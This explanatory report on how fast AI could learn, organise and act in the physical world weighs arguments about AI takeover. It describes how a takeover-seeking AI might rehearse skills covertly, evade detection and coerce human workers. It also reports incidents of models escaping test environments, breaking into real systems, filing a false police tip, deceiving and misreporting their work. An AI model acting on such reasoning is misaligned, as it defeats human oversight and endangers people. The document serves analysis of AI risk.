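Steinhardt did not think the critical batch size would be much of an obstacle to parallel learning, because developers already train models with batches in the millions. This size also tends to be larger for harder tasks. But a large batch only makes each update more accurate, without allowing one lesson to build on another.

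If a million medical students each attended the first day of medical school and then pooled what they learned, they would know that day's material extremely well, but none of them would be a doctor, because the second day's lessons depend on the first. A million AI instances have the same limitation if they all start the day with the same weights and share their results only in the evening. A person who studied for 2,500 years could build on the previous day's learning nearly a million times, but the instances would have done so only once, apart from whatever each worked out during its own day.

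A developer can update the weights more often, but only once there is a result to learn from. If an instance finds out within an hour whether its work succeeded, there can be 24 rounds of learning a day. When the result takes a month, as it might for a marketing campaign or a new crop variety, there can be only 12 rounds a year, however many instances are running.

Parallel learning is most useful for rare events. A doctor who sees 5,000 patients a year would wait about 200 years, on average, to see a disease that affects one patient in a million. If a million AI copies each saw 20 patients a day, they would see about 20 cases on the first day, and all of them could learn from those cases by the next morning. Doctors also share rare cases through medical journals, but publishing takes months and few doctors read every article.

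Averaging gradients can also destroy information. If an approach works in one company and fails in another, the two gradients may cancel out unless the model can tell the situations apart. New training can also damage older abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore usually test a new version before releasing it, which also takes time.

### Shared learning in use

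The procedure that Hinton had in mind has existed on a small scale for years. Since 2017, Google has improved the word suggestions on its phone keyboard by having phones calculate changes to a small model and then averaging those changes. But developers have mostly trained language models, fixed their weights and released them as numbered versions, so when one instance learns something useful, the others do not quickly learn it too.

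The code editor Cursor is an exception. In September 2025 its developer described how it trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. The company released a new version to users, recorded which suggestions they accepted, and trained the next version on the results. Each round took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted 28% more of those it made. This is parallel learning from a very large number of people, but the task is narrow and the feedback arrives within seconds.

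Instances can also share what they learn in writing, without any change to their weights. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that write short lessons from their successes and failures and look them up before later tasks. The thousand instances that wrote an operating system in 2026 could build on one another's work because they shared a codebase. Written notes are closer to human culture than to Hinton's procedure. They are quick to write and easy for people to check, but an instance has to find the right note and understand it. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations usually use those memories only with the same user, partly to protect privacy, so instances serving other users learn nothing from them.

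Models also learn from one another's output. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with the help of its R1 model. One of these smaller models solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 47% when the company trained the same model by trial and error instead. Copying a more capable model was cheaper and more effective than learning alone, much as it is for people. DeepSeek added that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more trial and error.

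Faults can spread in the same way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists named owls as its favourite animal much more often than before, although the lists contained no words. Harmful tendencies also spread this way. The effect appeared only when the two models had the same starting point, as copies do. If a model had goals that conflicted with human ones, training its successors on its output might pass those goals on without anyone noticing.

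### Go and the open world

All these methods spread knowledge that some person or model already has. *Limits to Learning* argues that finding new knowledge will remain slow for AI, because discovery takes trial and error and most new ideas fail. The engineers who sent people to the Moon could keep building rockets that exploded until they had learned to build ones that did not. Arctic explorers starved in places where Inuit families lived comfortably, because intelligence was no substitute for generations of experience with snow houses and local animals.

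The obvious counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with no human games to study. In three days it played 4.9 million games and became far better than any person. Someone who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many. According to the essay, Go is a special case because the program had a perfect copy of the game, which could supply as much experience as it needed, and every game ended with a clear result to learn from. The world outside the game has no such copy, and a simulated rocket or cell is only as good as what people already know about real ones.

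The essay concludes from this that no AI could take over the world at the first attempt. Nobody has done it before, so the AI would have nothing to imitate, and if it tried to practise, it would fail in ways that people would notice. More intelligence would not help much, because a mind without new data can "ruminate endlessly without getting anywhere". To illustrate this, the essay asks whether a researcher would rather have an IQ of 200 or immediate access to every scientific paper of the next fifty years.

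Go is one of several fields in which an AI can learn quickly by practising on its own. In mathematics and programming, it can test its own work, so it can make and correct millions of mistakes without waiting for the outside world. Much of computer security is similar, since an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the software. Learning is slower in medicine and politics, where each trial takes months or years and involves real people. Running a million trials at once still helps, but each one takes just as long.

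An AI planning a takeover could also learn from some precedents, since there are many written accounts of coups, frauds, hacking and propaganda, including why some of them failed. It could practise many of the necessary skills in legitimate jobs, such as testing a company's defences or negotiating contracts, and nobody would see its mistakes there as failed attempts to seize power. But it could not rehearse the whole plan. If a plan has 20 steps and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the plan succeeds only 36% of the time. A cautious AI might therefore wait. If a less cautious one tried and failed, its attempt might warn people of the danger.

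*Limits to Learning* warns that slow learning does not make AI safe. It considers a group of AIs much more dangerous than any single one, for the same reason that human groups achieve more than individuals. If AI agents ran part of the economy on their own, they could develop a separate culture that people would find hard to understand. This culture could advance faster with more agents. Meanwhile, people would forget how to manage without the AIs, giving the AIs a very strong bargaining position. The essay proposes giving AI agents incentives that keep any of them from gaining too much power, as people have tried to do with one another through the separation of powers.

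## Institutions and cooperation: how large groups learned to act together

Courts, parliaments and written laws are very recent inventions, and so are most other ways of getting thousands of strangers to act together. Some people in the Near East lived in settled villages by about 14,500 years ago, and farming began there nearly 3,000 years later. The first state arose in Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, about 5,500 years ago, so our species has had states for less than 2% of its existence.

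An *institution* is a set of customary rules that lets a group act together. Hunter-gatherers had institutions, such as rules for sharing meat, but these rarely organised more than a few thousand people.

### Why farming came so late

A state needs farmers because hunting and gathering takes so much land per person that large numbers of people could not stay in one place for long. Without pack animals, hunter-gatherers could also move only as much food overland as they could carry. To explain why large-scale cooperation came late, we therefore have to explain why farming came late.

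Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that the climate of the last ice age made farming impossible. Greenland ice records sharp swings in temperature and dust that sometimes lasted only a decade or two. Sea temperatures off California varied by about 8°C during the ice age, compared with about 2°C since. Floods and droughts that farmers now face once a century might have come once a decade. The air also contained about a quarter less carbon dioxide than at the end of the ice age, so plants grew less.

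Farming takes a long time to develop even in a good climate. People in the Near East developed it fastest, and they still needed about 4,000 years to get from simple hunting and gathering to village farming. They had to breed better crops, find a balanced diet with less meat, and reorganise the year's work. During the ice age, the climate would have changed many times before they finished.

People have invented farming independently at least seven times since the climate settled about 11,600 years ago, and there is no sign that anyone did so earlier. This is the best evidence for the theory that an unstable climate had prevented farming. If knowledge had been the only thing missing, it would be a strange coincidence for several unconnected populations to take up farming within a few thousand years of one another, after at least 30,000 years in which none did.

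Richerson and his co-authors show that slow population growth can't explain why farming began so late. An older theory held that people started farming when their numbers had slowly risen until hunting could no longer feed everyone. But a population that starts at 1% of what the land can feed, and can grow by up to 1% a year, reaches 99% of the limit in only about 920 years. Even 10,000 people could have filled the whole Old World in about 1,400 years. So people must have run short of food many times during the ice age without turning to farming.

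The theory has more trouble explaining why nobody farmed during the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* already existed. Richerson and colleagues answer that people did not yet behave like modern humans, and that the climate may have been less steady than it is now. If the first answer is right, people were still developing the necessary abilities, and climate explains only the later part of the delay. Researchers also disagree about which feature of the climate mattered. *The Ant and the Grasshopper* attributes farming to stronger seasons, which gave people a reason to settle and store food for the winter.

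If people had modern abilities by 50,000 years ago, as most archaeologists thought in 2001, they then waited more than 38,000 years for a climate in which they could farm, over three times as long as farming has existed. Critics who cite the length of the human rise as evidence that AI's rise would also be slow are treating this wait as time spent making progress. AI developers may have to wait for chips and power stations, but the length of an ice age can't be used to estimate how long those take.

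Some places with a good climate were slow to take up farming. People in eastern North America began to farm about 6,000 years ago, and those in California and Australia had not begun when Europeans arrived. Even in Mesopotamia, the first state appeared about 6,000 years after the ice age ended, a delay that the climate cannot explain.

### From villages to states

In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd (2001) argue that states took so long to develop because human instincts evolved in much smaller groups. People are loyal to their families and their tribe, and they resent inequality and being ordered around. A large society has to work around these instincts. Armies and bureaucracies do it by arranging small groups in a hierarchy, so that each leader deals mainly with a few people of nearly equal rank. Religions and nations use shared symbols to make millions of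 strangers feel like one tribe.

These arrangements can easily fail. Police can rob the people they protect, and soldiers in a regiment can become so loyal to each other that they arrange their own truce with the enemy. People had to learn what worked by trial and error, and changing a custom is hard when everyone's food supply depends on it. But successful institutions spread, because societies that cooperated better tended to conquer, outgrow or be copied by their neighbours.

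Researchers have tried to measure this process with Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used it in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* to compare 414 societies from 30 parts of the world, at 100-year intervals, from the beginnings of farming to as late as 1900. They recorded 51 features, such as whether a society had professional judges or coins, and combined them into nine measures, including population, levels of hierarchy, government, writing and money.

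All nine measures tended to rise together, and a single scale of social complexity accounts for 77% of the variation among the societies. The researchers also left out one world region at a time and used the others to predict its institutions. The predictions were accurate for North America and Africa, but poor for South-East Asia and for Oceania, where they had very few societies to test. Unconnected peoples seem to have needed much the same set of institutions to live in large groups.

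In many places, social complexity hardly changed for centuries or millennia and then increased greatly in a short time. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a society cannot remain large unless it quickly develops new ways to govern itself. For example, bureaucracies tend to appear around the time a ruler's territory first extends beyond a day's round trip from the capital, when the ruler can no longer supervise everything in person.

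The long flat stretches partly reflect thin evidence, because the researchers assumed no change where they had no sign of any. They also filled in the roughly 18% of the data that were missing using statistical estimates. In data this coarse, a "sudden" change can take a century or more. Still, if the pattern is real, people built their institutions in bursts, much faster than the length of the whole record suggests.

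### Whether copies of a model need institutions

Human institutions solve two problems. People have to want to do their part, even when they would gain from cheating or their family needs them elsewhere. They also have to know what their part is, which gets harder as the group grows.

Copies of one AI model might largely avoid the problem of motivation. They have no families to favour or careers to protect. If training has given the model a goal, every copy starts with the same one, and each can predict fairly well what the others will do. Dwarkesh Patel makes a version of this case in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). The head of a large company can read only a tiny fraction of what its staff write, and has to trust managers who may have their own aims. A company of AIs could put a copy of its best manager in charge of every team, and a central copy could read all their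 reports.

There are good reasons to doubt that copies of an AI would cooperate so easily. Copies share weights, but their users give them different instructions. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller, they work against each other. Copies might also not share their deeper goals. If training made a model want to keep itself running, each copy might care only about its own survival, like identical twins who both want the last place in a lifeboat. And rival companies train different models, which have less reason than copies to trust one another.

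Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. A human committee catches errors partly because its members know different things, but a copy that checks another copy's work may miss what the first one missed. Different models also share many errors, so using them helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the most accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them. This makes it harder for AIs to organise reliably, and also harder for people to use one AI to watch another.

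### Experiments with groups of agents

In January 2026 the company behind the code editor Cursor described its attempts to have many AI agents work on one program. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. They often held on to tasks for too long, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. When the company loosened the rules, the agents avoided difficult work and made small, safe changes. The company then made some agents planners, who divided up the project, and others workers, who each finished one task and ignored the rest of the project. With this hierarchy, hundreds of agents wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, although outside programmers complained that much of it would not compile.

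A month later, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran into the problem of identical minds. He had 16 instances of Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a chip can run. They did well while there were many separate faults to fix, but when they tried to compile Linux, a very large program, all 16 found the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of Linux, so that each instance had different faults to fix. The finished compiler could compile Linux and cost about $20,000 to make.

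None of these agents had a reason to cheat. They failed because they did not know who should do what, and they improved when people gave them something like property rights or a chain of command. So even copies with a common goal need some institutions.

Whether a group helps depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared single AI agents with several kinds of team in 180 set-ups. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Mistakes multiplied much more when agents worked independently than when a coordinator checked them. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program and could send each other messages. Their success rate was about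 30% lower on average than when one agent did both jobs.

These experiments used models from 2025 and early 2026, and progress since then has been fast. By the autumn, 10,000 agents had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem and 1,000 had written an operating system. A developer can reorganise a thousand agents by editing their instructions, and can try another arrangement the next day if the first fails. Human societies sometimes needed centuries for a comparable change. AI groups may therefore find good institutions very quickly, at least when each trial is short and its result is easy to judge.

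A takeover would require AIs to organise themselves for a purpose nobody gave them, and to hide it. Nobody has shown that they can do this on a large scale. There are small signs, though, that agents can organise without a plan from people. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery and colleagues had agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same name for something. Whole groups soon settled on one name, although no agent could see the group and nobody was in charge. OpenAI has also described a "message board" that emerged among its agents during training, although it intends most of them to work in isolation.

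### Slow adoption by human organisations

AI systems would also have to deal with existing human institutions. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that these will slow AI down greatly. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors for decades, until they rebuilt their factories around the motors and retrained their workers.

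Organisations also have good reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a system that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but researchers who tested it at a hospital found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The essay also cites an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to trust an AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable at less important ones, which would give them years of warning about its faults.

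The spread of AI agents in 2026 is the best evidence that AI can be adopted quickly. In February, Anthropic announced that sales of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, were running at more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice the rate at the start of January. The product had been generally available for less than nine months. Nobody had to rebuild a factory to use it, because it works with the computers and software that programmers already have.

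But the essay's obstacles are weakest in programming. A programmer can install an agent in a few minutes, without asking a regulator, and can test its work immediately. Even at Google, people still contributed to most code changes in September. Hospitals and courts cannot undo mistakes as easily, so we should expect them to adopt agents more slowly. The evidence from 2026 shows that adoption can be very fast in some kinds of work, but it gives us little evidence about how fast it will be in others.

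Organisations that are slow to adopt AI would delay a gradual takeover more than a sudden one. If AI gained control by gradually replacing people throughout the economy, cautious hospitals, courts and ministries would delay it, perhaps for decades. If it seized control suddenly, it might need access to only a few organisations, such as AI laboratories and the companies that run large data centres, which are among the fastest to adopt AI.

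### How quickly people notice trouble

AI can accomplish less through slow institutions, but these institutions may also be slow to notice when something goes wrong. Several incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take, which matters because people can stop a takeover only if they respond before it succeeds.

On 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police website, falsely stating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".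 The police had not noticed the tip because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*).

More serious incidents also went unnoticed for months. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The models had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses for released models, which helps explain the delay.

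OpenAI reacted much faster on 20 September, when an agent in training found a way out of its offline environment and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that an automatic monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

| Incident in 2026 | Time until the company noticed | Time from then until it acted |
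|---|---|---|
| False tip to the police | 72 days | 9 days, to inform the police |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Less than a day, to stop the tests |
| OpenAI agent reaches a chatbot | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours, to stop the training run |

The large differences are mostly in how long the companies took to notice, which ranged from minutes when a monitor was watching to months when nobody was looking. Companies can therefore become much faster if they decide to. Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* describes a new OpenAI system that should alert human reviewers within about 30 minutes of worrying activity.

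But even OpenAI's response in September would be slow compared with a very fast AI. From the escape to the end of the training run, a model that thinks 12 times as fast as a person could do about 33 hours of human thinking, and one that thinks 125 times as fast could do two weeks' worth. The table probably also makes detection look better than it is, since it can include only incidents that somebody found. These models were not trying to take over, and one that was would have a strong reason to avoid attention.

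People can save all of this time by finding a fault before release. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that OpenAI had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished product in a very competitive market, which counts against the view that commercial pressure always outweighs safety concerns.

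Such tests do not catch everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model, built to work for long periods, that failed in new ways once staff began using it. The tests before deployment had missed these failures, and OpenAI paused access until it had added new tests and monitoring. Shelving a model also mainly protects customers. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but sets "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. An AI that meant to seize power might start inside the company, before the company had decided whether to release it.

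Agreement among rival companies has taken much longer. In September 2026, more than three years after the leading laboratories did not join a proposed pause, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace. Reuters reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him. The same month, technology leaders met President Trump and signed an agreement to police themselves. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so each company is left to decide what to do if a rival breaks it.

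## Work on the physical world: experiments, machines and energy

A farmer who wants a better variety of wheat has to sow the seed, wait for the harvest and keep the best grain for the next year. That allows about a hundred rounds of selection in a century, however clever the farmer is. Much of humanity's rise depended on such slow work. People had to fire a pot to learn whether it would crack, and they had to dig and carry ore before they could try a new alloy. An AI would face similar waits whenever it needed to run an experiment, grow an organism, build a factory or move heavy material.

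### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in 2008 that these waits rule out a sudden transformation of the world by AI. His essay, The Technium's *Thinkism*, is named after his term for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He was responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out within hours how proteins fold, e-mails orders to several laboratories and has molecule-sized machines a few days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared.

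Kelly argues that an AI could not learn how cells age by reading everything scientists have written, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Physicists a thousand times as clever would still need a collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer simulation runs faster, but checking it against the real process takes as long as that process does. Kelly expects AI to accelerate science, but not to produce instant results.

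His objection is hardest to answer when several theories fit all the existing evidence. A better thinker may think of more of these theories and find an experiment that would distinguish between them, but still has to wait for the result.

Protein folding, the first step in the scenario Kelly rejected, has since become a test of his argument. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods, which could take months or years for a single protein. AlphaFold could replace so many experiments because it had learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century.

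Other discoveries came late because nobody combined the existing pieces. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, gives the example of hot-air balloons. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make them, but the first recorded flight came only in 1783. The essay also lists four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, use less material, run many at once, and choose them better. It describes a laboratory machine that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at a time, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

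Suppose exactly one of 1,000 materials has a property an AI needs, and each test takes a month. Testing them one at a time takes about 42 years on average. If each test can show which half of the remaining materials contains the right one, the search takes ten tests, or ten months. With equipment for 1,000 tests at once, it takes one month. It can't take less than that unless the AI finds a quicker test or works out the answer from existing data.

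In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accept that experiments would slow an AI down. But they expect AIs to look for ways to reduce the delay. For example, an AI could skip a test by building a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is right. Engineers did something similar with GPS satellites, providing clocks both with and without a correction for relativity.

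They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and mapped most of the genome in its last two years, using better methods and equipment. People can shorten physical delays by working on them, but in this case they first had to develop and build the equipment, which took years of laboratory work.

Better thinking therefore saves more time on a project that needs many short tests than on one that needs a single long test, and drug development needs both kinds of test.

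### Which steps AI shortened for rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used AI to discover rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*, a program called PandaOmics identified a protein, TNIK, as a target, and another called Chemistry42 designed a molecule to block it. The company's scientists reported in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2024 that they went from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug in about 18 months. Insilico says this stage usually takes two and a half to four years.

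The later steps have gone at a more ordinary pace:

| Step | Time or size | Time saved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and designing the drug | About 18 months | One to two and a half years, on the company's comparison |
| Phase IIa trial | 71 patients, 12 weeks of treatment each | No clear saving |
| Phase IIb trial | Left out in China | None, as the saving came from a change of plan |
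| Phase III trial | About 320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment each | No clear saving |
| Approval | Three to four years after Phase III began, if all goes well | No clear saving |

After 12 weeks in the Phase IIa trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while patients on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the investigators still wanted longer and larger trials. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase III trial in July, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September. The lead investigator gave the estimate of three to four years in the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*.

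Insilico began the project in about 2019, so approval in 2029 or 2030 would come ten or eleven years after the start. Finding the target and designing the drug in an afternoon would have saved only another 18 months.

The year of treatment is hard to shorten because the disease develops slowly and side effects may appear late. Recruiting at more hospitals would fill the trial sooner, but the last patient would still need 52 weeks. Doctors might find an early sign, such as a substance in the blood, that predicts how a patient will be doing a year later. But they would have to follow patients for a year to check the predictions before they could trust it, the same problem Kelly saw with simulations.

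Insilico did save time by skipping a step. Drug companies often run a Phase IIb trial to compare doses before they pay for a large Phase III trial, but Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico decided to go straight to Phase III in China. An AI could make the same decision, but it would risk running the large trial with the wrong dose.

An AI trying to take over might not face such long delays. Regulators demand a lot of evidence because a medicine has to help patients without harming them, and an AI that did not care about harm could skip many of the tests. It might not need new biology at all, since stealing money and breaking into computers don't require clinical trials.

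### Using what people have already built

People had to invent nearly every machine they use, and then make the tools to build it. Writing on *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect an AI to repeat this. They argue that it would run on human computers and take control of human machines. It could then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it needed nothing more from people.

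If they are right, an AI would inherit today's power grids and chip factories all at once, without repeating the 12,000 years of development that began with the first farms. The settlers of New Zealand inherited the ocean-going canoe in the same way.

An AI would still depend on people at first. Computers stop as soon as they lose power, and a data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for only a few days. People operate the power stations, repair the cables, make replacement chips and drive the lorries that deliver them. An AI that killed these workers, or lost their cooperation, before it had enough robots to replace them would soon stop running.

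However, an AI could control people while it still depended on them. Farmers needed oxen to pull their ploughs for thousands of years, and the oxen gained no power from this. An AI could pay human workers, threaten them or hide who they were working for. Unlike oxen, workers could refuse to continue if enough of them found out in time what was going on.

The dependence could last for many years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's debate opponent expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI might find a better way of making things than human industry has. But an AI would need experiments to develop a new kind of manufacturing, so Kelly's objection applies much more to this part of their argument than to the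 use of existing machines.

### How fast robots could build robots

Extra machines are of little use today without people to operate them, so the supply of workers limits how fast industry can grow. If robots could do every physical job, factories could make their own workers, and industry could grow as fast as it could copy itself. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, describe how this might happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AI would direct human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers. They estimate that the robots and their factories could double about once a year with present-day physical technology. Later doublings would be faster because manufacturers get more efficient with experience, and molecule-sized machines might eventually copy themselves within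 days or weeks.

Robots can multiply only if they build replacements faster than they wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives an exact threshold. Let r be the number of new robots that each existing robot produces per year, counting all the mining, power and factory work that goes into them, and let δ be the share of robots that wear out each year. In the simplest case, the robot population grows only if r/δ is greater than 1, and it then doubles every 0.69/(r − δ) years. If robots last five years on average, δ is 0.2, and the outcome depends heavily on r:

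- If r is 0.9, the number of robots doubles about once a year.
- If r is 0.25, it doubles about every 14 years.
- If r is 0.15, it shrinks unless people build more.

The full model multiplies r/δ by e^(Ka), where a is the number of robots and K describes how their number affects their productivity. If K is positive, robots become more productive as they become more common, so robots that could not replace themselves at first may start to multiply once people have built enough of them. If K is negative, perhaps because good materials run short, growth eventually stops.

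*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the doubling time. Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) used US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from all the others in 2017 to calculate how fast all the industries could expand together if robots and computer chips replaced workers. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly change the result.

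This is far faster than today's growth, mainly because an automated economy could reinvest much more of what it produces. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double its total output, because it has few robots and not enough machine tools to make many more. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Without fossil fuels, even the fully automated economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

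William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, also of Forethought, suggest a faster start in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They suppose that a robot replaces a worker paid $50,000 a year and earns its owner five times as much. A $100,000 robot would then pay for itself in less than five months, so the number of robots could double in months if owners spent the earnings on more of them. But this assumes that the time needed to build factories doesn't limit growth, and that every robot earns as much as the first, although the price of robot labour would fall as robots became common.

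MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that duckweed, a small floating plant, can double its weight in less than two days. So the laws of physics allow much faster copying than any factory has achieved. But duckweed only has to make more duckweed, whereas a robot economy has to make everything from bearings to power stations.

The weakest assumption in Binder's calculation is that robots could do the work. His tables list how much steel and electricity a factory uses, but they contain no evidence about whether a robot could do a bricklayer's job. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some remote jobs require spatial reasoning and real-time control. That is plausible for planning and steering, but less certain for fine handling, which also depends on good hands and a sense of touch.

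Some jobs may resist automation longer than others. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labor ran short. This works only if those workers can learn the remaining task and are willing to do it.

Mines are another possible limit, because a new one may take three years to open. Industry could still double more than once every three years, since companies could open eight times as many mines in each three-year round if they planned far enough ahead. A more serious problem is having to use poorer deposits, which need more machines and energy per tonne. Binder replies that mining is only about 1% of output, so its costs could rise a lot without slowing growth much.

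Governments could also forbid automated industry. Binder doubts a ban would last, because a country with a two-year head start would have four times the output of its rival. The same incentive would make it harder for people to stop AI from gradually gaining control of industry, even if everyone could see the factories being built.

### Robots in late 2026

Machines can easily do long division, which is hard for a child, but have trouble picking up an unfamiliar object, which a child does easily. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds it to a model of economic growth. In one example, computers can automate a cognitive task after about 11.5 years and a physical one only after 92. The example assumes the world's AI computing starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows about 22% a year. The dates are useless as a forecast, because a single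 training run of 10^26 operations uses 10,000 times that starting amount. The model still shows how physical work could hold back growth long after AI can do office work well.

Robots are improving quickly. When Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 model in July 2026, Parada (2026) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still followed fixed programs or had a person controlling them remotely. On 10 November the company announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) ("Google tests humanoid robot in Mercedes-Benz factories") describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from Apptronik, took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed,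 with a 96% success rate.

A 96% success rate is impressive for a humanoid in a real factory, but a robot that made 1,000 attempts a day would fail 40 times, and someone would have to deal with each failure. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. The model also runs on remote servers, which delays the robot's responses.

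Sorting brackets is much easier than building a robot. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's results for the July model on a robot with five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 32% of attempts at a dustpan task. A robot with simple grippers did better, inserting parts precisely in about 90% of attempts. DeepMind says the November model succeeds 30% to 100% more often than earlier versions, depending on the task, but even a doubling would raise the success rate for screwing in a bulb to only 72%.

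Simulation is already replacing some of the physical practice. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) ("Google's robots do more than 200 tasks"), Gemini 4 Argon turned camera recordings of a real scene into thousands of simulated trials, which let the robots learn new tasks in weeks instead of months. Kelly's critics predicted this kind of saving, although the robots still needed real demonstrations.

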